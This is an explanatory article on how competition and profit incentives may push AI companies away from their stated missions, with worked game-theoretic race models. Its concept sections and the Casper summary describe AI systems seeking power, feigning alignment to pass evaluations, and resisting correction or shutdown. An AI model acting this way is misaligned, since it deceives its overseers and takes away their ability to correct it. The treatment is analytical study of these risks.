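# Competitive pressure and misaligned objectives in companies that build advanced AI

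## AI companies and the idea of a misaligned objective

AI companies are the firms that train the most capable artificial intelligence models. In the United States, they are mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its subsidiary Google DeepMind), Meta, and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Several of them say that they build AI for the good of humanity. People disagree about how much that purpose guides what the companies do, and some of the doubters use terms from AI safety research. In that field, a *misaligned* system pursues something other than what its overseers, or the people it affects, want.

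The companies' stated purposes are similar. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity. Google DeepMind's mission, as given on its page *Finding humour in AI*, is "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires it to balance a public purpose against its stockholders' financial interests and the interests of anyone its conduct materially affects. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it first sold shares to the public, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's for-profit business now has the same legal form.

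Building advanced AI costs a great deal of money. OpenAI added a for-profit business in 2019 because, it later wrote, it expected to need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence, more than donors would give. In February 2026 it announced $110 billion in new investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and Nvidia (OpenAI, *Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). By November it had reportedly raised a further $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). Anthropic went public the same month and raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial share sale in history, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

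AI companies also get money from customers. OpenAI counted more than nine million paying business users of its chatbot ChatGPT in February, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by late October and still had $131 billion in hand, which suggests that investors had so far paid for rather little of the work. But the company had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, and it will need a lot more money, from customers or other sources, to meet that commitment.

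A mission to benefit humanity is hard to enforce because that benefit, unlike revenue or valuation, is not expressed as a number. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) made a narrower point about OpenAI, saying that it will be hard to hold its boards accountable for safety because its mission statement does not explicitly mention safety. OpenAI responds that the wording changed over the years to serve the same goal.

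### Model, company, industry

From here on, a system's *objective* means what its choices in fact promote. A gym that sells more memberships than it has room for, and makes them hard to cancel, has an objective closer to collecting fees than to keeping people fit, whatever it advertises. People arguing about AI companies often conflate three separate things that can go wrong in AI development.

A trained model can have a misaligned objective. Developers train chatbots partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly. People tend to like flattery, so a model may learn to flatter users when its developers wanted it to help them.

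Like the model it trains, an AI company can have a misaligned objective. Its charter may name the benefit of humanity as its goal while, over the years, its decisions about what to release, whom to hire and which research to fund together serve to increase revenue. This can happen without anyone in the company lying, because each decision may look like a reasonable step towards the mission.

The industry as a whole can also produce an outcome that is nobody's objective. Each company may release models sooner than it thinks wise because it expects its rivals to do the same, and the result is a pace that none of them chose. Similarly, when the front row at a football ground stands up to see better, the rows behind have to stand too, until the entire crowd is standing with no better view than it had sitting down.

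These failures can occur separately. A well-meaning company can train a misaligned model by mistake, a company that cares only about money can train a model that does exactly what its owner asks, and well-meaning companies can still race one another. Each failure needs a different remedy. Better training methods might fix the model, and boards, pay schemes and law influence the company. Addressing the race requires a *common rule*, a limit on development that binds every competitor.

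Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) make a similar division in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. Apart from deliberate misuse, they distinguish an "AI race", in which competition pushes people to deploy unsafe AI though this serves nobody's interest; organisational risks, mostly accidents that arise from complex systems and weak safety culture; and "rogue AIs", models that their makers cannot control. The second category matches the earlier division only loosely, because they treat a corporation's incentive to put profit before safety as part of the race. They have no separate category for a company whose objective has drifted from its mission, with or without rivals, which is the case most of the writers below have in mind.

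Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed expert opinion on the race, among other AI risks, in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In this Delphi study, 272 experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. They rated competitive dynamics 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tied for the highest of 24 risks. On average, they gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 under business as usual, and about 7% if companies and governments take pragmatic precautions. The study counts a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, as well as more than a million deaths, so its threshold is well below human extinction.

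### The borrowed vocabulary

Suppose a city wants a reliable bus service. Reliability is hard to measure, so the city tracks the share of buses that reach the terminus on time. That figure is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for a hard-to-measure goal. It is probably a decent guide as long as nobody's pay depends on it. Then the city ties the operator's contract to the figure, and drivers who are running late begin to skip stops where passengers are waiting. More buses reach the terminus on time, but the service gets worse. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal when it becomes a target.

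The amount of harm depends on how hard the operator tries to raise the figure. A driver who mildly wants to look good will skip a stop now and then. An operator with a large bonus at stake and a team of analysts will search for every way of raising the figure that the contract failed to rule out. The effort and resources that go into such a search are the *optimisation pressure*. A small gap between proxy and goal that does little harm under weak pressure may do a great deal under strong pressure. Hendrycks and colleagues call it "proxy gaming" when an AI optimises a flawed objective to an extreme degree.

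*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival, because these help with almost any goal. Similarly, a student who hopes to become a surgeon and another who hopes to sail round the world will both want savings and good health. The thesis is the usual reason for expecting an advanced AI to seek power, even if its final goal isn't sinister and nobody gave it a desire for power.

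*Corrigibility* is a system's readiness to let its overseers correct it, change its goals or shut it down. If the owner of a house asks for blue when a wall is already half green, a corrigible decorator stops, even if they still think green was the better choice, rather than locking the door and finishing the wall.

Finally, *deceptive alignment* means behaving as overseers want only in order to pass their tests, while keeping another objective. An example is a learner driver who keeps to the speed limit in front of the examiner but plans to speed once licensed. A learner who means to drive well but gets careless a year later has a different fault, because in the deceptive case the other objective is already present during the test and explains the good behaviour. The two cases can be very hard to tell apart from outside.

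### Runaway optimisation

People who compare companies with dangerous AI often say that a process has "run away" or "gone feral", but this claim can't be tested until it is defined. *Runaway optimisation* is the pursuit of a target with two testable features: the pursuit increases the means of pursuing the target further, and nothing inside the process stops it.

Suppose a company spends an amount *R* this year on raising its target metric, and its success brings in *kR* to spend on the same metric next year. If *k* stays at the same value above 1, spending goes *R*, *kR*, *k*²*R* and so on, growing without limit. If *k* falls below 1 as the company gets bigger, as happens to a bakery once the neighbourhood has enough bread, the growth stops by itself. Investors who put in money because they have seen the metric rise are part of this feedback loop. A company that relies on money it would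 have received anyway may be growing fast without being in such a loop.

The brake on a company's pursuit of its objective has to be internal. It could be a person or rule that cuts back the effort when the company has enough of what it is pursuing or the harm is too great, much as a thermostat turns off a boiler once the room is warm. A chip shortage or a new law could also limit the effort, but neither counts as a brake because it comes from outside the company. If a brake exists on paper but has never been tried, it is unclear whether it works.

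It also matters whether one is testing a single company or the whole industry. A company might be able to stop, and do so, while spending in the rest of the industry kept growing.

### Corporations as AI

The comparison between companies and dangerous AI is older than OpenAI. The 2013 blog post *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* was inspired by a thought experiment circulating at the time. ("Singularity" is a name for the moment when machine intelligence outgrows human control.) In the thought experiment, people press a button whenever an AI gives a right answer, and the AI's goal is to collect button presses. The AI behaves well while it is weak, but once it is powerful enough, it kills everyone and installs a machine that presses the button very fast.

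The blogger's response was that "we already have one of those". The post argues that profit-maximising firms have on the whole added a lot of value to the world, but that they also harm people in many important cases and are very good at getting what they need. Perhaps profit was for a long time close, but not identical, to human welfare, so that firms made money by inventing things and pleasing customers until they grew strong enough to reshape the world to suit themselves. On this account, profit was a proxy for welfare that worked until optimisation pressure became strong. The post offers the idea as a hasty thought with "about a million caveats". Although its title refers to corporations, by the end it treats the whole market economy as the AI.

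Two science fiction writers took up the theme within days of each other in December 2017. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, began with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the job of picking strawberries and improves itself until it destroys civilisation and covers the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang replied that technology companies already behave like this. He also argued that their owners find the story so plausible because they expect a superintelligent machine to stop at nothing, as they themselves did. In a passage that Salon (2017) quoted, he wrote that Silicon Valley capitalists have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". The claim about companies and the claim about their owners' psychology could each be true without the other. A reply the following month, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*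 (2018), identified the psychological idea as projection and objected that a likeness between companies and AI gives no reason to think the AI will never arrive.

Charlie Stross called corporations "slow AIs" in a keynote to the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Leipzig, later published as *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018). In Boing Boing's (2017) summary of the talk, corporations show what happens when people build machines that optimise for one kind of growth above every moral consideration, and the executives nominally in charge project their fear of these machines onto computers. The word "slow" distinguishes corporations from the AI of the thought experiments, but the phrase also implies that people can learn how such an optimiser behaves by looking at the centuries-long record of corporations.

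*Analogies between scaling labs and misaligned superintelligent AI* (Casper, 2024) applied the comparison to companies that build advanced AI: OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. None of the three earlier pieces was chiefly about such companies. ("Scaling labs" are companies that improve their models largely by making them bigger.) The post appeared on 21 February 2024 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work. Its intended readers work on the risk that a subtle gap between an AI's incentives and human wishes could end in disaster, and many of them work for these same companies or depend on their research. Each of the post's six headings pairs a worry about AI systems with something the companies had done.

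| Heading | The worry about an AI system | What Casper points to in the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned incentives | Its incentives differ subtly from what people want | The need to make money, court investors and attract users; staff whose values and backgrounds do not represent humanity well |
| Power-seeking | It gathers resources and influence | Valuations in the billions, lobbying, strategic secrecy, and a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, might seek trillions of dollars for hardware |
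| Lack of transparency | Nobody can see how it works inside | Selective publication, non-disclosure agreements, and poor explanations after incidents such as Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatening users |
| Deception | It pretends to be aligned in order to pass evaluations | Constant assurances that safety comes first; OpenAI's statement, when the *New York Times* sued it, that "regurgitation" of training text was a rare bug |
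| Incorrigibility | It resists correction or shutdown | The events of November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed Altman and pressure from staff and investors reversed the decision |
| Subverting constraints | It modifies itself to get round its limits | OpenAI's quiet removal of a ban on military contracts from its policies |

Under the first heading, Casper makes the general argument that optimising for a company's goals is not the same as optimising for human welfare, so Goodhart's law applies. Under the second, Casper argues that each company has to keep enlarging its models to stay competitive, which drives the others to do the same.

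Casper is more guarded about deception, and thinks the companies are much more likely to mislead by leaving things out than by making false statements. The post gives one clear exception, the "regurgitation" statement, in which the company said it was working to drive the fault to zero. Casper argues that it never could, because developers train these models precisely to reproduce text from the web.

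The main examples under the last three headings all come from OpenAI. Casper mostly treats the companies as a group but warns against false equivalences between them. He says that Anthropic puts more weight on safety than the others by almost every standard.

Near the end of the post, Casper asks the reader to imagine an AI agent that had done everything on the list, and suggests that its makers would surely shut it down and question the design choices that had led to it. The post's stated aim is more open criticism of the companies and of their influence over safety research, and Casper does not ask for them to be treated as the agent would be. Some commenters objected to the comparison, including an employee of Google DeepMind. Casper had already conceded that the companies consist of human beings, that they are "very different from AI systems", and that the analogy fails in many other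 ways, which the post does not list.

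## Why competing companies move faster than they would together

Casper argues that each AI company has to keep enlarging its models because its rivals do. This can happen even if no company means any harm, and people inside the companies recognize the problem. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would also pause. He replied "I think so", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would prefer that. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) introduces its study of the problem with this exchange.

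From here on, *racing* means developing faster than the companies would under a common rule. A company can move very fast without racing if the whole industry would have agreed to that speed. Economists study the difference between companies' speed under competition and their speed under a common rule, using models in which every company knows the danger, acts in its own interest and makes no mistakes. If such companies still go too fast, better information and more sensible managers won't be enough to slow them down.

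### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random from the range 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever levels of safety the losers chose.

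The number μ is the upper limit of a team's capability, and it determines how much skill matters. Total safety lowers a team's score by one point, so if capabilities range up to 10, a careless team will seldom overtake a much more capable one. If they range only up to 0.1, the outcome depends almost entirely on how much precaution each team takes.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. They call *e* the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind whose AI works, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

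They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All *n* teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team then avoids the loss *e*. On the other side, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has just added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so

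*s* = μ/(*en*),

or *s* = 1 when the formula gives more than 1.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. Every team would be better off if all of them chose total safety, since each would win just as often with no risk of disaster. But any one team could then improve its odds of winning by lowering its safety level, and the others would have to follow.

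The number of teams also matters, because a team in a crowded race will probably lose. Carelessness hurts it only in the few cases where it would otherwise have won, so it has less reason to be careful. Halving the enmity has the same effect as halving the number of teams, because only their product, *en*, appears in the formula. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest joint projects and mergers.

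A less expected result is that disaster can become more likely when teams know more about capability. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the biggest risks. If every team knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the top two matters, and the leader takes fewer precautions when that gap is small. For two teams with full enmity and μ = 2, the probability of disaster is zero when no team knows any capability, including its own, 33% when each team knows only its own, and about 42% when everything is public. Complete ignorance is never the more dangerous case in this model, though public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low.

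Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely, but it has the opposite effect when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only unusually weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. At an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%.

It is unclear how much of this applies to real companies, which know something about their rivals from published test scores and product releases. In the original model, the highest score always wins, so even a tiny lead is decisive. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to a race between two states in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. They found that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when a small lead nearly settles the outcome. Otherwise, states that discover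 a wide gap relax, and this outweighs the extra danger from states that find they are nearly level. The danger of AI companies watching each other so closely thus depends on how much a small lead improves their chances of winning.

### Racing for something with a negative expected value

In the first model, the only drawback of safety for a team is lost points. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Safety lowers the risk of "doom", the paper's word for an existential catastrophe, but delays AGI's arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, each devotes a larger part of its own to speed, so the industry moves faster and AGI, if it arrives, is more likely to bring doom.

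They also found that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value is negative, but the firms still race. In an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

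Firms can keep racing even when they would all do better if nobody raced, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the firm that wins the race to AGI gains 100, every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 40% as long as any firm is racing. A single firm would expect to gain 60 and lose 40, for a net gain of 20. With five firms, each has a one-in-five chance of the prize, so it expects to gain 12 and lose 40, for a net loss of 28. If nobody raced, each would get zero. But a firm that drops out while the other four continue expects to lose 40, so all five keep racing.

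This would explain how the head of an AI company can warn about catastrophe, call for regulation and raise billions for development in the same month without being a hypocrite. In the Harris School's article, Bueno de Mesquita similarly says that firms may support industry-wide rules because such rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. This explanation doesn't prove that any given executive is sincere, since a company that was only posturing would say the same things.

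Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms exceeds the critical number. With few firms, more resources can make AGI safer, because a firm that expects to gain from success has reason to spend some of them on making sure it survives to benefit. Above the critical number, more resources make doom more likely. A tax on computing power could therefore raise the risk in an industry of two or three companies and lower it in a crowded one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

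*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a starker result, in which making the catastrophe larger deters nobody. The catastrophe appears in every player's payoff, so it cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. In the invented example, too, the loss of 40 was the same for the firm that raced and the firm that dropped out. This cancelling is less plausible when a company's own haste adds to the danger, because the company then has some self-interested reason to slow down.

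Competition doesn't always speed companies up. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that firms may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. The race to the bottom they describe requires an advantage for the firm that moves first, and it becomes more likely the more similar the firms' technologies are. So whether competition speeds companies up depends a good deal on how much danger a company's own speed adds and how much it gains by arriving early.

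### The value of a month

The economist Li Gan models both quantities in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when an AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research (training stronger models) and safety research. It chooses one share for capability research, *x*, and keeps it throughout the period. Safety research gets 5% and customers get the rest.

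Computing power doubles every six months whatever the companies choose, and better models help build their successors, so progress accelerates. At a research share of 50%, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and half of the progress comes in roughly the last three. Cutting the share to 25% lengthens the period to only 22 months, because a slower company has more chips by the time it reaches each stage.

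Gan measures danger as a *hazard*, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. The monthly rates add up to a cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*). For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, a probability of about 11%. A probability of 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39.

Hazard accumulates with each month a capable model is in use. It also accumulates with each advance in capability, because nobody yet knows the properties of the stronger model being trained. Safety research lowers both kinds of hazard. In Gan's calibration, a year of it multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36.

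Delay therefore has a cost as well as a benefit. The companies spend longer living with dangerous models, but they know more by the time they meet each new one. At the 50% research share, one more month of delay adds about 2.6% to cumulative hazard through longer exposure and removes about 10.8% through extra knowledge. (These percentages are hundredths of a unit of *H*, so 1% means 0.01.) The net saving is about 8.3%, allowing for rounding, and Gan calls it the value of a month, *V*. Formally,

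*V* = *H*′(*x*)/τ(*x*),

where *H*′(*x*) is the cumulative hazard that a little extra research adds, per unit of research share, and τ(*x*) is the number of months it saves.

In this model, the case for delay depends entirely on safety researchers using the time to learn. If they learned nothing, a month of delay would only add a month of exposure, and *V* would be negative at every speed in this calibration. Neither racing companies nor companies acting together would want to slow down.

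Under Gan's assumptions about learning, *V* is highest at high research shares and falls as companies slow down, so the first month of delay is worth a lot and later months are worth less. A company keeps slowing until another month is worth only just enough to justify what the company loses by waiting. That threshold depends on who is choosing and what they are competing for.

### Three stopping rules

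Take a common rule first. One research share applies to every company, and whoever sets it wants the largest total payoff for the companies together. Delaying everyone by a month lowers cumulative hazard by *V*, which makes all the companies more likely to survive and collect their profits. It also makes them wait a month longer for those profits, which costs them *r*, the monthly discount rate. Some company will win the market whether they all arrive in March or in April, so the delay takes nothing from the industry as a whole on that account. The companies accept further months as long as *V* exceeds *r*, and they stop at

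*V* = *r*.

Now let each of *N* companies choose for itself, but suppose that a lottery decides who gets the prize, so speed can't improve anyone's odds. Gan assigns each company 1/*N* of the industry's hazard and assumes that a catastrophe at any one of them ruins them all. If one company delays by a month, the total hazard falls by *V*/*N*. That protects every company's profits, but the company that delayed counts only the protection of its own, and it alone pays the cost *r*. It stops when *V*/*N* = *r*, or

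*V* = *Nr*.

An externality is a benefit or harm that falls on someone other than the person making the decision. For example, a factory upstream from a town pays for any filter it installs, while the town gets most of the clean water.

Finally, bring back the contest. Each company has a business worth *B* and also a chance of winning a prize Π, which stands for commercial leadership. Arriving one month earlier than a rival multiplies a company's odds against that rival by exp(κ), so κ measures how sensitive the contest is to a head start. When all the companies are level, each wins with probability 1/*N*, and a company that delays alone by a month lowers its chance by κ(*N* − 1)/*N*². Multiply that by the prize Π and divide by what the company expects to have, *B* + Π/*N*, and the proportional loss comes to κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Here π is a label for the prize's share of the industry's total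 value, Π/(Π + *NB*), and has nothing to do with circles. A company now stops when

*V*/*N* = *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*,

and multiplying both sides by *N* gives the racing rule,

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Gan calibrates the model with three companies, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a prize worth half of the industry's value (π = 0.5) and κ = 0.075. With that κ, a company a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were level.

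Discounting then contributes 0.25% a month to the right-hand side, the hazard that each company does not count contributes 0.50%, and the contest contributes 7.5%. The total is about 8.3%, or 33 times the figure at which companies under a common rule would stop.

If a month of delay would lower cumulative hazard by 5%, companies bound by a common rule would accept it, since they would lose 0.25%. A racing company would refuse to delay alone, because it would gain a third of the 5%, about 1.7%, and lose 2.75%, nearly all of it from worse odds of winning the prize.

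### From three companies to two or four

The gap between the rules makes a large difference to the outcome.

| Case in Gan's calibration | *V* needed to justify another month (% a month) | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, no contest for the prize | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
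| Three companies, common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two companies racing | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four companies racing | 10.6 | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 months | 81% |

Putting only 0.06% of computing power into capability research is close to stopping it completely. The companies still finish in under six years because Gan assumes computing power keeps doubling every six months, which makes it almost 3,000 times as large by the end. Investors seem unlikely to pay for all those chips while the companies barely improve their models. A rule that could delay arrival by at most 12 months seems more plausible. The best such rule puts 7.7% of computing power into capability research and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, which is still dreadful.

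Adding a company to the race raises the hurdle for delay because each company then accounts for a smaller share of the industry's hazard and has one more rival to take the prize from. The prize becomes a smaller share of the industry's value, since there are more businesses worth *B*, but this only partly offsets the effect of the extra rival.

This result assumes that the industry's hazard at a given speed stays the same regardless of the number of companies. If each new company instead adds its own full hazard, the contest's contribution peaks at three companies and then declines, so a company may slow down as others enter. Total danger still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one company to five.

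In all three models, therefore, more competitors mean more danger in most circumstances. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams care less about safety because they will probably lose anyway. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms, while Gan gives each new company its own. Their agreement is some reassurance that the result doesn't depend on one modelling choice. But all three models assume that arriving first is an advantage, and none of them accounts for the usual concerns about monopoly that a merger would raise.

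### If every company published everything

Suppose instead that the companies had to publish every capability finding immediately. They would all work from the same frontier, and a discovery by one would move the others forward just as far. Gan calls this the ideal form of open source.

No company could get ahead, so the contest would no longer reward speed. The hazard externality would also disappear, because each company's research would change everybody's arrival date and everybody's hazard in the same proportion, 1/*N*. A company would get a fraction of the benefit of its own speed and bear the same fraction of the added danger, so the two fractions would cancel. It would therefore compare *V* with *r*, exactly as under a common rule, and the industry's average research share would fall to 0.06%, compared with 0.33% if only the contest were removed.

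Gan's result is consistent with the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that knowledge of rivals is usually dangerous, because the two models involve different kinds of knowledge. In the Armstrong model, a team learns how close its rival is but still has to beat it. In Gan's, a company receives what its rival has found, so it no longer has to race to find it. An AI company that announces a high test score but keeps its method secret shows rivals how close it is without giving them what it found.

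Real releases fall well short of the ideal. Companies that delay publication keep a head start until they publish, and any research they withhold restores a private incentive to hurry. Gan's model also leaves out foreign companies, which can use published findings. Gan assumes that the danger comes from misaligned models, so the result doesn't cover harm that people might do with published methods. The result is better read as an explanation of why secrecy makes racing worthwhile than as a recommendation to publish everything.

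### Assumed speed, assumed danger

Several of the model's most striking numbers are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group gave the figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about them. Gan also assumed that racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research, and chose κ so that the racing rule would produce that share.

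The 7.5% for the contest is what remains after subtracting discounting and uncounted hazard from the value of a month. Nobody measured it by observing how customers or investors reward a head start. The calculation does show that if a month of delay is worth 8.3%, and companies that understand this still race at 50%, then discounting and uncounted hazard, which together come to 0.75%, can't be the reason.

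Companies might race simply because they think the danger is much smaller. Gan repeated the exercise with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed. A month is then worth 1.7% at the racing speed. The common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe to 3.8%, so racing is still far more dangerous, but the contest explains less of the difference. Below about 11.8%, discounting and the hazard externality would push companies beyond the assumed speed even without a contest. At 10%, for example, a month is worth only 0.63%, less than the 0.75% from those two forces.

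In the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites, the median estimates of the danger are 5% to 10%. The surveys did not ask about a takeoff at full speed, and Gan reasonably expects that estimates would be higher if they assumed one. Still, someone who puts the danger near the survey figures should conclude from this model that companies would race even if being first won them nothing.

Even when the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, the contest's share of the added risk depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Gan also tried the reverse order. If each company counts the whole hazard from its own research but still competes for the prize, it stops slowing at *V* = *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, or 2.75% a month. The probability of catastrophe is then 33%, and removing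 the contest closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The average of the two orders is 65%. When the probability at full speed is 25%, the contest's share is 69% if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second, with an average of 44%.

These figures can't be reduced to a single correct answer, because the two forces multiply, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided into a part due to its width and a part due to its height. Counting only a third of the hazard triples the weight of every private reason to hurry, including the prize. In Gan's model, either force without the other leads to a research share of 3.1% or less, so quoting the 91% alone gives the misleading impression that the contest accounts for nearly all of the effect.

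Gan also fixes the share of computing power spent on safety research, at 5%. The model's payoffs include no income from customers during the takeoff period, so a company free to choose would move all the computing power that serves its customers into safety research. When Gan instead imposed a 25% safety share on every company, the companies used the added safety to go faster, raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe fell only to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% for the same safety share under a common rule. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that covers safety audits but sets no limit on speed, will not slow the race.

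A short takeoff period makes matters worse. If the same total danger is concentrated in nine or twelve months, each month spent with a dangerous model carries more risk, so delay is worth less. With κ at its original value, the companies then put the maximum of 95% into capability research.

Requiring each company to choose one research share for the whole period probably makes slowing down look less attractive than it could be. Gan places three quarters of the full-speed hazard in the second half of the capability range. The AI Futures Project raises a related objection to constant limits on research computing, that they provide most of the extra time early on, when models are weaker and the time is less useful. Companies that could move quickly at first and slow down near the end might get more safety from a shorter delay.

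The common rule in Gan's model is the one that would be best for the companies. The calculation leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, which would be a reason to go even slower, and what customers would lose by waiting years for better models.

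## When rivals hold back: theory, experiments and the events of 2026

In Gan's model, each company chooses one research share and keeps it, so none of them can respond when a rival slows down. Real companies watch one another's releases and change their plans. A company that sees a rival slow down may slow down too or try to get ahead. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that rivals can restrain each other when both want to avoid the same bad outcome. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) works out when two profit-maximising AI companies would do this without government intervention.

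### A threshold that moves

At every moment, each firm in the model chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Firms can advance faster than the threshold, but they can't speed it up.

A disaster can happen only when the more capable firm is above the threshold. Both firms then face the same risk, which may grow as that firm moves further above the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit grows at rate *a* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *b* with its rival's. Since *a* is larger than *b*, both firms earn more when they advance together.

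*Pacing* means advancing in step with the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh call full speed "racing", even when two firms go at full speed because both prefer it and so are not going faster than a common rule would allow.

Suppose the firms are level, exactly at the threshold, and that the hazard above it is a constant λ. If both go at full speed, their profits grow at rate *a* − *b*. They discount future profits at rate *r*, and their chance of having survived shrinks at rate λ. Per unit of current profit, the whole stream is worth

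*R* = 1/(*r* − (*a* − *b*) + λ).

If both pace, profits grow at only *g*(*a* − *b*), but there is no hazard, and the stream is worth

*P* = 1/(*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as full speed when its denominator is no larger. The discount rate cancels, which leaves

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*).

The right-hand side is the growth that both firms give up by pacing. If *a* − *b* is 0.10 and *g* is 0.5, it is 0.05. With time measured in years, profits would grow by about 10% a year at full speed and 5% under pacing, so the firms gain from pacing if the hazard above the threshold is at least 5% a year. When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use the same condition but replace λ with an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would give full speed the same value.

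### Why full speed can persist

If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), the firms won't pace for long, because either firm can get at least *R* by going at full speed, whatever its rival does, and that is more than it would get from pacing. So this threshold is also where pacing becomes an equilibrium, but full speed remains an equilibrium at hazards well above it.

Suppose a firm with a small lead is at the threshold, and its rival will go at full speed whatever the leader does. If the leader slows for a while, it avoids the hazard λ but gives up (1 − *g*)*a* of its own growth, so slowing alone is worthwhile only if λ is greater than (1 − *g*)*a*. If both firms slow, each also gains (1 − *g*)*b* because its rival takes fewer of its customers, so a smaller hazard is enough to make slowing worthwhile. A firm that is level or behind has even less reason to slow alone, because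 its rival would push the frontier above the threshold anyway.

The table uses invented values of *a* = 0.30, *b* = 0.20 and *g* = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
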